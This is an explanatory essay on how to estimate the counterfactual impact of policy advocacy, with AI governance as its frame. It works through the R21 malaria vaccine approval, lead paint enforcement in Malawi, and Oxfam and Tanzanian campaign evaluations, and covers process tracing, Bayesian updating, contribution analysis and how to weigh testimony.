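# Estimating the counterfactual impact of AI policy advocacy and governance work

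## What it means to say that advocacy changed a policy

AI policy advocacy is the attempt to persuade governments and companies to adopt particular rules, institutions or practices for AI. Governance work is broader and also includes the research behind such rules and the efforts of the officials who write and enforce them. The counterfactual impact of this work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every estimate of impact rests on an argument about it. Donors need such estimates to choose between grants, and so do people choosing between a government post and a think tank job. The same difficulty arises outside AI. The man who ran a vaccine campaign in 2023, for example, wrote down his doubts about its impact within days of winning.

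### The R21 malaria vaccine

On 2 October 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended R21, a malaria vaccine. UNICEF and Gavi, which buy vaccines for most African countries, could not order it until WHO had prequalified it, which means checking that the manufactured product meets WHO's standards of safety and efficacy. On 20 October Josh Morrison, the head of an advocacy nonprofit called 1Day Sooner, posted *Help Needed in Push for a Rapid Malaria Vaccine Rollout* (joshcmorrison, 2023), which asked for help persuading WHO to treat R21 as urgently as it had treated the COVID-19 vaccines. The group called for a public timeline, asked the philosopher Peter Singer to raise the matter in an op-ed and encouraged journalists to question the agencies. It expected prequalification to take until at least January, and probably longer. On 21 December the University of Oxford (2023), where scientists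 had developed the vaccine, announced that WHO had prequalified it.

A week later, joshcmorrison (2023) wrote in *joshcmorrison's Quick takes* that he did not know whether his group had been the "but-for cause" of the approval, meaning that the approval would not have come when it did without the group.

The size of any effect depends on when WHO would have approved the vaccine anyway, and 1Day Sooner's own evidence supports two different dates. Its *Malaria Vaccination Status Report* (2023), published shortly before the approval, put the usual gap between recommendation and prequalification at about 270 days, which implied a decision around July 2024. WHO took 80 days, so by this baseline the approval came about six months early. But the group also noted a rumour that WHO had already sped up the process, and that some insiders expected a decision before the end of 2023, in which case the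 campaign gained little or nothing. Singer, in *A bargain in saving lives*, conceded that people disagreed about how long the process needed to take.

The rumour fits the other evidence better. In early October, before the campaign began, a WHO spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that prequalification was "well on the way" to completion. A commenter on the launch post quoted this and wondered how much lobbying WHO would help. The spokesperson's remark is weak evidence by itself, because WHO had an interest in appearing to move quickly. But WHO also planned to start the rollout in mid-2024, which 1Day Sooner thought might be impossible unless prequalification finished by the end of 2023. Approval in December was therefore close to what WHO's own plan required. The campaign could plausibly have brought approval forward by some weeks, but not by six months.

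Morrison thought the campaign most likely influenced the agencies through their press offices, where questions from major news outlets may have caused alarm. He had no internal message linking the date to those questions, which would have been close to conclusive evidence (what evaluators call a "smoking gun"). He was more confident about an earlier campaign, on reimbursing kidney donors, because he had seen some of the text of the Trump administration's actions in advance.

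### Four claims that people run together

"We changed this policy" can mean that without the advocacy the policy would not exist, would have come later, would have had different content, or would have been less likely. These claims need different evidence and describe impacts of different value, and it is easy to switch from one to another within a sentence of an annual report.

The strongest claim is that a policy would never have happened without the advocacy. Nobody could sensibly claim this about the prequalification of the R21 malaria vaccine. WHO had already recommended the vaccine and would almost certainly have prequalified it eventually, so the dispute is only about whether advocacy made that happen sooner.

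When advocacy brings a policy forward, the estimate of how many months or years it gained is often the weakest number in the calculation. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity that campaigns against lead paint, tested paint on sale in Malawi in late 2020 and took the results to the national Bureau of Standards. Malawi already had legal limits on lead in paint, but the Bureau had never enforced them because it did not know that local paint contained lead. It began enforcing them after seeing the results, and its director of testing confirmed that the study was the reason. This is much stronger evidence of causation than in the R21 case. To estimate the programme's value, LEEP (2021) assumed that enforcement would have taken nine years to begin without the programme, instead of one year with it. It said of the eight-year difference, "This is a guess". On that guess, the programme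 cost $14 for each year of healthy life, or the equivalent in income, that it saved. The cost would be $21 if the true gain was four years and $12 if it was twelve. It changes proportionally less than the number of years gained because some of the programme's costs also grow with that number. LEEP's larger 2024 model covered 13 countries, most of which had not yet begun enforcement, so for those countries both dates in the comparison were forecasts.

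When advocacy changes a policy's content, its impact is the difference in value between the policy with the change and the policy without it. Suppose a parliament would pass an AI law anyway, and a group persuades the drafters to add a duty to report serious accidents. The group's impact excludes the parts of the law that would have passed without it, so it is the value of the new duty minus the value of anything the drafters dropped to make room for it.

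The claim about probability is the most modest of the four and usually the one that best fits the evidence. An advocate can seldom know that a campaign changed the outcome, but may have good reason to think that it made success more likely.

### The basic formula

Probability also gives the simplest way to put a number on impact:

expected impact = V × (P₁ − P₀)

Here V is the value of the policy, P₁ is its probability with the work and P₀ is its probability without it. If a policy is worth 100 units and a campaign raises its chance from 40% to 50%, the campaign is worth 10 units. The formula also covers claims about timing, where V is the value of having the policy during the extra months, and claims about content, where V is the value of the changed clause. If the claim is that the policy would not exist without the work, P₀ is zero.

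Of ten such campaigns, five will win on average. Four of the five would have won anyway, and one won because of the work, assuming that no campaign turned a win into a defeat. The chance that a winning campaign was decisive is therefore one in five, or (P₁ − P₀) divided by P₁. All five winners can tell much the same story about their meetings, op-eds and victory. A funder who credits each of them with the full 100 units will overstate their total impact by a factor of five.

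Advocates tend to leave out P₀, and research offers little help in estimating it. Animal Ask, a group that studies which campaigns animal charities should run, reviewed the academic literature on lobbying for estimates of how much lobbying adds to the baseline chance of success. It found one study that isolated this effect, an experiment on a smoking bill in New Hampshire. Of the legislators who received a coalition's emails, 50% voted to pass the bill, compared with 42% of those who did not. This eight-point difference is in individual votes, and it could change whether a bill passes only if the vote is close.

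A donor's impact also depends on whether someone else would have funded the work anyway. Founders Pledge's *How we think about expected impact in climate philanthropy* starts with this question, and if someone else would have, the grant had no impact. If the chance of that was one half, a grant to the campaign above was worth 5 units, though the campaign itself was still worth 10.

The difference between P₁ and P₀ can also be negative. In a 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article on evaluating advocacy, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt warned that early successes may rouse the opposition and make later change harder.

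### Overdetermined outcomes

An outcome is overdetermined when it had several sufficient causes, so that removing any one of them would not have changed it. If a bill needs five votes in a committee and gets seven, no single supporter was decisive. Under the but-for test, none of the seven gets credit, even though the bill passed because people voted for it.

Most of the strangeness goes away when we look at the chances beforehand. Suppose two groups lobby the same minister. Each has an even chance of persuading her, independently of the other, and she will act if either succeeds. The policy then has a 75% chance. Without one of the groups it would have a 50% chance, so each group adds 25 points. A quarter of the time both succeed, and the policy would have happened without any one of them. Each group still contributed, in the sense that its work raised the probability of the policy when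 neither could know whether the other would succeed.

The example also shows why separate contributions need not sum to the joint effect. Together the two groups raised the policy's chance by 75 points, but their separate contributions sum to only 50. If the minister instead acts only when both groups persuade her, the policy has a 25% chance, which falls to zero if either group does not take part. Each group can then truthfully claim the full 25 points, and a donor who funds both and adds up their claims will count the same policy twice.

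Real campaigns mix the two patterns. Teles and Schmitt hold that no successful advocacy effort is the work of a single organisation, and they trace the US health care reform of 2010 partly to academic research on costs and partly to political organising that had little to do with health. This shows that the reform had many causes, but not whether each was necessary. WHO's own timetable, pressure from the vaccine's developers and 1Day Sooner's campaign are all possible causes of the R21 approval. Accounts of what prompted that campaign also differ. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote, in Marginal Revolution's *No child left behind accelerate malaria vaccine distribution* (2023), that an earlier post of his had galvanised the group, while Morrison's launch post thanked a forum user called Nathan for raising the question.

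### Defeats and blocked bills

A defeat does not prove that the work was worthless. A campaign that raises a bill's chance of passing from 40% to 50% will still lose half the time, but its expected value is the same whether it wins or loses. Teles and Schmitt compare health care reform with the American push for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions, which had comparable resources and a similar strategy but never reached the Senate floor. They suggest that the difference in outcome may have been mainly luck. Some failed campaigns also have lasting effects. By their account, the failed campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US constitution led to court decisions that achieved much of what its supporters wanted.

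Still, a losing campaign doesn't automatically deserve credit. If the bill never had a chance of passing, P₁ and P₀ were both close to zero and the work achieved little, at least on that bill.

Most proposals fail even when no one opposes them, so a group that opposes bills can build a long record of wins without having any influence. Animal Ask found an extreme case among animal-protection bills in two Australian parliaments, one federal and one state. Every government bill had passed, and every private member's bill had failed. A lobbyist who opposed only the private members' bills, or supported only the government's, would have had a perfect record, but it would not be evidence of influence. If opposition cuts a harmful bill's chance of passing from 10% to 5%, the opponents' impact is five percentage points, even if the bill fails.

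Lobbyists who keep a proposal off the agenda altogether leave almost no trace, since there is no bill to count or vote to record. A tally of bills can therefore understate opponents' influence, because it can omit the most effective blocking while giving full credit for the least effective.

### Who does the work, and at what stage

Safety advocates are groups and individuals who press for policy mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as its use to build weapons or the loss of human control over it. Consumer groups, trade unions, civil-rights organisations and AI companies also lobby on AI, mainly for other reasons, but they sometimes ask for the same clause as safety advocates. This is one reason why AI policy outcomes are likely to be overdetermined.

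Teles and Schmitt use "advocacy" broadly; the summary of their article at BetterEvaluation includes research and journalism along with lobbying. When estimating impact, it helps to separate three activities, because each has a different counterfactual. For outside advocacy (lobbying, open letters, press campaigns), the question is what officials would have done without the pressure. For policy research, it is whether someone else would have supplied the same idea or evidence in time. For someone who takes a government post, it is what the next candidate would have done in the job. An official may draft an entire rule and still have little counterfactual impact if that candidate would have drafted much the same one.

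Each of these people can act at several points. *Assessing advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, draws on several models, including the political scientist John Kingdon's work on how issues reach the agenda. Here, it is enough to divide the policy process into four stages. At the agenda stage, officials decide whether to take up a problem. A public letter, a worrying experiment or a civil servant who puts the subject in a minister's briefing may influence that decision. Drafting settles the content, and researchers with usable wording and officials with access to the text have an advantage. Adoption is the vote or the signature. Lobbyists and allied legislators try to change the odds of approval, and staff inside government negotiate the final terms. During implementation, agencies write detailed standards, hire inspectors and decide whether to enforce the policy, while outsiders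 supply evidence or complain about delay.

LEEP's success in Malawi came at this last stage, since the limits on lead were already law. 1Day Sooner also entered late, after WHO had recommended R21, and much work remained after the approval it wanted. The Serum Institute of India, which makes the vaccine, still had to test batches in India and Africa, according to a commentary in the Daily Maverick (2024). A commenter under the forum post *Malaria vaccine R21 is pre-qualified* said about $500 million still had to be raised for distribution. 1Day Africa, the group's African counterpart, later warned in HealthTimes' *New Report Details Huge Malaria Vaccine Gap* that 10 million potential doses would go unordered and unused in 2024. Even if the campaign brought the approval forward by six months, children did not necessarily receive the vaccine six months earlier.

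## Process tracing and contribution analysis

Process tracing is a method for judging whether a campaign was decisive or would have won anyway. The evaluator takes a single outcome, lists the rival explanations and checks for the evidence each should have left. To conclude that the campaign was decisive, the evaluator needs evidence that is likely to exist only if it was. Political scientists have used the method for decades to explain events such as wars and revolutions, and aid agencies adopted it later. In a report for the Swedish expert group EBA (2021), Barbara Befani wrote that, to her knowledge, Oxfam was the first to apply it to development work, in an evaluation of a health campaign in Ghana.

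### From a claim to a list of traces

The evaluator first states the outcome narrowly. The claim that "the government started to take AI accidents seriously" is hard to test, but the evaluator can check the claim that "the bill published in March required companies to report serious incidents" against the bill's text and date.

The evaluator then needs rival explanations for the outcome. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett suggests looking for them in the campaign's own plan, in the explanations that officials and reporters give, in social-science theories about similar outcomes, and in a checklist of other possible causes, such as an election or another organisation's work on the same problem. He warns that evaluators often investigate the campaign's account in depth and give the others only a cursory look. The rival explanations must also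 be ones that some informed person would defend. Showing that a clause didn't get into a bill by accident, for example, adds little support for the claim that a particular lobbyist put it there.

The evaluator then breaks each explanation into steps. *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (Melanie Punton and Katharina Welle, Centre for Development Impact, 2015) recommends that every step specify who did what and lead directly to the next, with no leaps such as "training will lead to new policies". Suppose a group says it supplied the clause on incident reports. It might say that it wrote the text and sent it to the bill's sponsor, that the sponsor's staff copied it into a draft, and that it stayed in the bill until publication. For each step, the evaluator writes down what should exist if the step happened: for example, an email with the text attached, or a draft dated after the email that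 contains the clause. The evaluator does the same for each rival explanation. If the staff took the clause from another state's law, the bill should share that law's phrasing and definitions, and the staff's files may contain a copy of the law.

The evaluator looks for evidence only after setting out the steps in the explanation. The Centre for Development Impact's guide treats the explanation as only as strong as its weakest link, because every step has to hold. When several steps are uncertain, the explanation is weaker still. If each of four steps is 80% likely, independently of the others, the chance that all four happened is only 41%. But the group may have had influence even if one step did not happen, since its idea may have reached the sponsor by another route, such as a newspaper article.

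### The four tests

Some traces are much stronger evidence than others. The usual classification, which goes back to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, sorts evidence by whether it is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Evidence is necessary if it must exist whenever the explanation is true, and sufficient if finding it is enough to establish the explanation.

| Test | Necessary? | Sufficient? | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
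|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The claim is a little more likely | The claim is a little less likely |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | The claim holds | The claim is somewhat less likely |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | The claim holds and its rivals fail | The claim fails |

For the reporting clause, the sponsor's attendance at one of the group's briefings would be a straw in the wind, because sponsors attend many briefings. Timing is a hoop test, because the claim fails unless the group wrote its text before the clause appeared in a draft. An email in which a drafter mentions pasting in the group's text would be a smoking gun, but its absence would prove little, because she could have pasted the text without mentioning it. A complete and accurate log of where every clause came from would be doubly decisive, because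 it would either confirm the claim or rule it out. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely get such evidence.

*The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) explains that these categories are ideals, and that two tests of the same type can differ greatly in force. Passing a hoop test means little if almost anything could pass it. For example, 1Day Sooner can have hastened WHO's approval of the R21 vaccine only if its campaign began before the approval. It did, but so did the efforts of everyone else who was pressing for the vaccine. Mahoney takes an example of a more demanding hoop test from Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's research on the Indian state of Kerala. If women there have high status, their literacy and life expectancy should be high too. Kerala does well on both while India as a whole does poorly, so passing this test is real evidence that women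 in Kerala have high status.

The absence of a smoking gun weakens a claim more when that kind of evidence is common. For example, severe undernutrition would show that people in Kerala consume too few calories. It is widespread in the rest of India but comparatively rare in Kerala, and Mahoney concludes that this counts quite heavily against the claim.

### Bayes' rule and an invented case

Bayes' rule replaces the four categories with degrees. If H is the claim and E a piece of evidence, then

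odds of H after finding E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The odds of a hypothesis H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. P(E | H) and P(E | not H) are the probabilities of finding evidence E if H is true and if H is false, respectively. In a hoop test, P(E | H) is close to 1, so failing to find E greatly lowers the odds of H. In a smoking-gun test, P(E | not H) is close to 0, so finding E raises the odds many times over.

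Suppose the group claims that the bill would not include the incident-reporting clause without the group's work. Before looking at the record, an evaluator gives this claim a 20% chance of being true, the share of winning campaigns that were decisive in the earlier example of ten campaigns. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The evaluator then finds the group's distinctive wording in the first draft, and thinks the chance of this was 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. Dividing 0.6 by 0.05 gives 12, and multiplying the initial odds by 12 gives odds of 3, or a probability of 75%.

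Then a memo surfaces showing that the sponsor had the clause before meeting the group. The evaluator puts the chance of such a memo at 0.05 if the claim is true, since the sponsor could have found the clause on the group's website, and at 0.5 if it is false. This divides the odds by ten, to 0.3, and the probability falls to about 23%. If the clause is worth 100 units, the best estimate of the group's impact is now 23 units. If the group had reported only the matching wording, a funder would have estimated 75.

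The evaluator has to account for the connection between the memo and the group's wording in the draft, but not for the order in which they were found. If the group's claim is false, its wording reached the draft by some other route. For example, the sponsor may already have had the clause from a source that the group also used. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how likely the memo is, given that the wording appeared in the draft. Treating the two finds as unrelated could give either of them too much weight.

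The formula also shows how much to infer from missing evidence. If the group's wording had been absent from the first draft, the probability of the claim would have fallen from 20% to just under 10%. A letter from the sponsor thanking the group for the clause would be much rarer, with a chance of, say, 5% if the claim is true and 0.1% if it is false. Finding the letter would raise the probability of the claim from 20% to 93%, but not finding it would lower the probability only to 19%.

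### Contribution analysis

The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis to assess whether a programme made a credible contribution to an outcome alongside other influences. Kane, Levine and colleagues describe six steps in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*. Evaluators set out the causal question, then the theory of change (the chain of events by which the work was meant to produce the result), with its risks and rival explanations. They gather existing evidence on that chain, draft the contribution claim and the challenges to it, look for more evidence, and revise the account. Kane and colleagues add a seventh step, in which the organisation uses the findings to improve its work.

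Both methods follow a chain of events and consider rival explanations. They differ mainly in how they treat a single piece of evidence. Process tracing has a rule for how much each piece should count, based on how likely it would be under a rival explanation. Contribution analysis has no such rule. It aims for a plausible, evidence-based narrative and does not try to prove anyone's role, according to Hopkins in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*. An evaluator can therefore accept a link because the evidence fits, without noticing that it fits a rival explanation equally well. However, contribution analysis pays more attention to context and to the other organisations at work, which suits policy campaigns with many participants.

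The quality of the result depends heavily on the theory of change, and evaluators disagree about what a good one looks like. The Centre for Development Impact (2019) complained that anything with boxes and arrows seemed to qualify. Befani and Mayne proposed using process-tracing tests to check each link in a contribution analysis. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016), they applied them to a teaching programme meant to improve girls' school results and judged the combination better than either method alone.

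### The health campaign in Ghana

Each year Oxfam GB, the British arm of Oxfam, drew a random sample of its mature projects for review. Under its draft protocol for policy work, *Process Tracing*, evaluators were to pick up to three outcomes, write a "causal story" for every plausible explanation of each, compare the stories with the evidence and then score the project's contribution. Gavin Stedman-Bryce's *Effectiveness Review* (January 2013) used process tracing to evaluate a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana, which Oxfam ran with a coalition of Ghanaian organisations.

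The campaign had published a report on 9 March 2011 that attacked Ghana's National Health Insurance Scheme. The insurance authority and the World Bank had said that the scheme covered two-thirds of the population, but fewer than one in five Ghanaians could be benefiting, according to Oxfam's *Don't copy Ghana's health insurance* (2011). The authority criticised the report, and Oxfam (2011) published a reply on 25 March. The next year, the head of Ghana's delegation told a ministerial conference in Geneva that the report had "prompted us to revise our figures". The news site MyJoyOnline, which quoted the speech, gave the new figure as 34% of the population, down from the 67% the government had previously believed.

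The Centre for Development Impact's guide sorts the evidence in this case by type. The claim that the campaign had made Ghanaian groups better at working together rests on straws in the wind, such as an increase in the range and volume of advocacy after the report came out. The claim also passed a hoop test, because there had been little coordinated advocacy for free health care beforehand. Punton and Welle classify the Geneva speech as a smoking gun for a different claim, that campaign pressure made the authority change how it counted members. Ghanaian officials had spent months disputing the report and had no obvious reason to credit it if the report had played no part.

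The speech is unusually good evidence, but only about the correction of an enrolment figure. The campaign wanted tax-funded free health care, and the correction is at most an early step towards that. Punton and Welle go too far when they also take the speech as strong evidence against the possibility that the authority was revising its method anyway. An official can truthfully say that a report prompted a revision even if an audit would have forced the same revision a year later, in which case the campaign changed only the timing.

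### Party manifestos in Tanzania

The Hunger and Nutrition Commitment Index ranks 45 governments by their political commitment to reducing hunger and malnutrition. *Process Tracing the Policy Impact of ‘Indicators’* (te Lintelo, Munslow and colleagues, 2019) examines the index's influence in Bangladesh, Malawi, Nepal and Zambia. According to the paper, people often assume that such indices affect policy but rarely demonstrate it. In Tanzania, experts surveyed for the index saw no strong commitment to nutrition in the main parties' manifestos. PANITA, a network of more than 300 civil-society organisations, worked with a cross-party group of about 40 MPs to change this before the 2015 election. They put their recommendations into a pocket-sized booklet, launched it in parliament in February 2015 and later discussed it with the ruling party's secretary general and six members of its manifesto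 committee.

Punton and Welle (2015), in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, discussed the Tanzanian evaluation, which was still under way, alongside the Ghanaian one. The Tanzanian evaluation combined contribution analysis with process tracing. Its evaluators searched the 2010 and 2015 manifestos for 114 terms related to nutrition and interviewed four MPs and 23 officials, campaigners and UN staff. They also checked whether the booklet had reached the right people in time and whether they had passed it on.

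Mentions of nutrition in the ruling party's manifesto rose from one to 15. Mentions in the manifesto of the opposition, with which the campaign had had much less contact, fell from five to no more than two. A civil servant on the ruling party's drafting committee confirmed receiving the recommendations from MPs, but the evaluators could not find another member to corroborate this. Several donors and charities were working on nutrition in Tanzania at the time, but as far as the evaluators could tell, none had lobbied MPs or parties about the manifestos. The evaluators concluded that the campaign had contributed to the ruling party's manifesto, but made no such claim about the opposition's.

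The contrast between the parties supports this conclusion, but it also fits a rival explanation that the evaluators did not test separately, which is that the ruling party could have put its government's policy into its manifesto without any lobbying. The outgoing president, Jakaya Kikwete, had declared himself a "nutrition champion" and issued a national call to action on nutrition in 2013. The evaluators pointed out that the new candidate, John Magufuli, helped to shape the manifesto and seemed less interested in nutrition than Kikwete, but they inferred his level of interest from his later record as president. Text copied from the booklet might have settled the matter, but they found none in either manifesto.

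### Objections and replies

The Tanzanian evaluators also asked for parliamentary records, to check what MPs had done for the campaign, and never got them. Such gaps are normal, because lobbyists and officials do much of their business in private. When an expected trace is missing, Raimondo says in *Process Tracing* that evaluators should ask whether they had full access to the record and whether their sources might be hiding something. The answers can change the result a good deal. Suppose an email from the group to the drafter would exist with 90% probability if the group's claim were true and 10% if it were false. An evaluator who can read every email and finds none should lower the claim's probability from 20% to about 3%. If she had an even chance of missing such an email, she should lower it only to about 13%. Oxfam GB's protocol lets evaluators leave gaps deliberately, by not questioning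 officials when that might harm a campaign, provided they explain how this weakens the findings.

Evaluators usually know the outcome before they start, and often much of the evidence, so they can choose tests that the favoured explanation will pass. Suppose any one document has a 5% chance of containing the group's wording by coincidence. A match in a document that the evaluator named in advance is strong evidence. But if she searches 20 unrelated documents and reports only the match, it is very weak evidence, because the chance of at least one coincidental match is 64%.

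The standard remedy is to write the tests down first. Beach and Pedersen, whose textbook Punton and Welle adapted for their guide, recommend this. TASO, a British research centre for higher education, passes on similar advice from Ricks and Liu. Bennett points out that people who run programmes have an advantage over historians because they can decide at the outset what evidence to collect. An advocacy group could keep a dated file of its proposed wording and the people who received it. Bennett also warns that staff may choose measures that flatter them. For example, a group could file phrases so common that some bill is bound to contain them.

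However, nobody can list every useful trace in advance, and Bennett defends using evidence that investigators find by chance. A doctor who suspects a rare illness after a surprising test result runs another test on the same patient, and it would be absurd to insist on testing a different patient instead. Similarly, an evaluator can form a new explanation from one document and test it on others from the same case, as long as those documents are independent of the first.

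The likelihoods are also matters of judgement. The Centre for Development Impact's guide concedes that one researcher's smoking gun may be another's straw in the wind. In the invented case, a sceptic might think the group's wording fairly ordinary and put the chance of a coincidental match at 0.2 instead of 0.05. The match would then raise the claim's probability to 43% instead of 75%, and the memo would lower it to 7% instead of 23%. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) reworked the Ghana evaluation with explicit probabilities in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, and argue that stating the criteria openly reduces confirmation bias. It also lets a critic see which number to dispute. But the numbers remain guesses, and the Centre for Development Impact's *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* prefers a "middle path" in which evaluators use the tests and a scoring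 guide without formal updating. Bennett thinks the full calculation is impractical for most studies but may be worth doing for the few most important pieces of evidence. Welle and Punton (2015) caution in *Process Tracing in Impact Evaluation* that even the informal version takes a lot of time and close knowledge of the case.

A harder problem arises when two explanations are both true. Bayes' rule requires a list of explanations that exclude one another and cover every possibility, but a sponsor may want a clause for her own reasons and also need a group's help to draft and defend it. Evidence of her earlier interest would then weaken the claim that the group gave her the idea, but not the claim that the clause would have failed without the group. The usual solution is to treat each combination as a separate explanation: the sponsor alone was enough, the group alone was enough, either would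 have been enough, or it took both. This works only if the evaluator can think of traces that distinguish them, and Bennett admits that these can be difficult to find. Nobody can be sure that the list is complete either, which is one reason Bayesians never assign a probability of 100%.

Some philosophers doubt that evidence from a single case can establish causation. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the Ghana campaign. Surveys and speeches could show that the public demanded free health care and that officials came to support it, but not that the officials would have held back without the demand. The philosopher Rosa Runhardt proposes comparing the case with similar ones in which the supposed cause was absent. Wang argues that evidence from within the case can partly resolve the difficulty, because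 different causes tend to produce outcomes with different features, which makes the details of an outcome evidence about its cause.

A group's distinctive wording in a bill is one such feature. It is evidence of where the language came from, but not of what the sponsor would have written otherwise. Process tracing also cannot measure the size of an effect, as both Raimondo and IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* point out. An evaluator who is certain that the group supplied the clause must still estimate how much worse the bill would have been without it.

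## Testimony from policymakers, allies and opponents

Often no document explains why an official accepted one argument and ignored another, so evaluators interview the people involved. A drafter may know who sent her a clause. She can only guess whether her department would have thought of it otherwise, though her guess may be better than anyone else's.

### Whom to ask, and when to name the group

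Evaluators usually interview officials who drafted or approved the policy, the advocacy group's allies and opponents, and people who followed the issue without taking sides, such as reporters. The order of the questions affects the answers. An evaluator who begins by asking an official whether the group's briefing was useful will probably hear that it was. She learns more by first asking how a clause got into the bill, who wanted it and what the official had read, and seeing whether the group comes up. Then she can name the group and ask what the official would have done without it. If the official praises the group, she can ask for details she can check, such as the date of a meeting or a draft that changed afterwards.

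An official's failure to mention a group is only weak evidence that the group had no influence. Suppose a junior aide takes an argument from the group's report and puts it in a briefing without citing the report. The minister may act on the argument and honestly say she has never heard of the group.

### Bellwether interviews

Bellwethers are influential people whose jobs require them to follow many policy issues, such as legislators, journalists and business leaders. The Harvard Family Research Project began interviewing them to evaluate the Packard Foundation's ten-year programme to bring universal preschool to California. Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* recommends that at least half of the interviewees have no special connection to the issue. If such people know a campaign's arguments, they are more likely to have learned them from the campaign than from their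 own work.

The interviewees do not know in advance which policy the evaluator is studying. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes a California evaluation in which they knew only that the subject was education policy for children. The evaluators first asked which three issues of any kind were at the top of the state's agenda. They later asked about preschool, including who its main advocates and opponents were and how likely the state was to adopt it within five years. They interviewed 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008. The later round added 30 local leaders, so a fair comparison between the two years would leave them out.

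Bellwether interviews can show that an issue has risen up the agenda, but they are much weaker evidence of why. Preschool might have risen up California's agenda because of the campaign, a new governor or a budget surplus. AEA365, a blog for evaluators, suggests using the interviews retrospectively to help assess a campaign's contribution to political will. To do that, the evaluator would also need to ask how each person heard about the issue, or compare California with a state that had no campaign.

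The method would be harder to apply to AI in Washington today, because few influential people there can have avoided the subject. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. An evaluator would have to look for something narrower, such as whether influential people bring up the loss of human control over AI without prompting.

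### Founders Pledge's ranking of witnesses

Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, uses referees and written sources to check a policy group's account of its own impact. Its guidance on policy organisations ranks witnesses from the most to the least desirable:

1. Well-informed people with an incentive to play down the group's role, such as a rival organisation.
2. Well-informed people with no incentive to mislead, such as officials who worked directly on the policy.
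3. Well-informed people with an incentive to mislead, such as the group's campaign partners.
4. People who know less about the group's role.

People seldom admit something against their own interest unless it is true. Two think tanks that compete for the same donors would each like the credit for a law, so if one says the other did the work, that is probably true. A campaign partner, by contrast, might have praised the group whatever it had done.

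Unlike rivals for credit, opponents of a policy may want to exaggerate a group's role, because a law looks less legitimate if a narrow interest seems to have written it. They usually allege regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own benefit at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some of these accusations, particularly when they come from companies that stand to gain. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that name for the tactic of alleging capture in order to oppose regulation. Critics of the 2023 US executive order on AI had a similar reason to stress the role of the think tank RAND in drafting it. Lobbyists who lose may also prefer to tell their clients that a powerful opponent beat them.

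Credit from one source can be much stronger evidence than credit from another. Suppose that before any interviews, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a group was decisive in passing a law. A competing think tank might have a 20% chance of crediting the group if it was decisive and a 2% chance if it wasn't. If the think tank did credit the group, the evaluator's estimate would rise to 71%. An opponent who wants to discredit the law might have a 60% chance of crediting the group if it was decisive and a 40% chance if it wasn't. If she alone credited the group, the estimate would rise from 20% to only 27%.

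Asking what each witness would have said if the group had made no difference is a better way to judge testimony than any fixed ranking of witnesses. The answer can change over time. Before a vote, an opponent may dismiss a group as a fringe that legislators can ignore, and afterwards she may blame the same group for the result.

### Flattery, credit and memory

Officials also have more reasons to mislead than their place in the ranking implies. They expect to deal with the same advocates again, and they lose nothing by thanking them. Coffman and Reed describe a scale on which advocates rate legislators' support for a policy and their own confidence in each rating. The lowest confidence applies, for example, when a legislator professes to "love the issue" in a small meeting where she feels pressure to be positive. Ratings based on direct contact with the legislator can still qualify for the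 highest confidence, even though most flattery happens in direct contact.

Formal acknowledgements can mislead too. US agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cite comments that they reject, and Love argues that they do so to build a record that will stand up in court. An advocacy group that measures its influence by counting its citations in final rules may therefore be including many comments that the agency rejected.

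Officials may not accurately describe what persuades them, either. In a survey that Tran and colleagues also cite, 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This answer reflects well on regulators, so it should be treated with some caution. Other research in the same review finds that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Both findings could be true, since businesses can afford to produce data, but a regulator would probably mention only the more flattering one in an interview.

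Politicians like to take credit for decisions, and Rishi Sunak is describing his own record when he recounts how the UK's AI Safety Institute began. Civil servants who were persuaded by a confidential source may point to a published report instead, giving its authors credit that belongs to someone else.

People who take government posts can overstate their influence without saying anything false. One critic recalled an organisation reporting that someone it had placed in government wrote a memo on an AI safety decision for the US National Security Council. According to the critic, the administration had ignored the memo and done the exact opposite about a week earlier.

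Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memories. Once a law has passed, people tend to recall its passage as more likely than it seemed at the time, which makes the campaign look unnecessary. They may also overstate the campaign's influence if they remember one dramatic meeting and forget months of routine drafting. Interviewing people sooner helps. In spring 2006, during mass demonstrations over US immigration reform, evaluators at Innovation Network felt they could not interrupt the coalition they were studying. They developed the "intense period debrief", an interview or focus group held shortly after a burst of activity, to record what had happened in private. The people they debriefed were campaigners, though, so this method does little to correct for flattery or self-interest.

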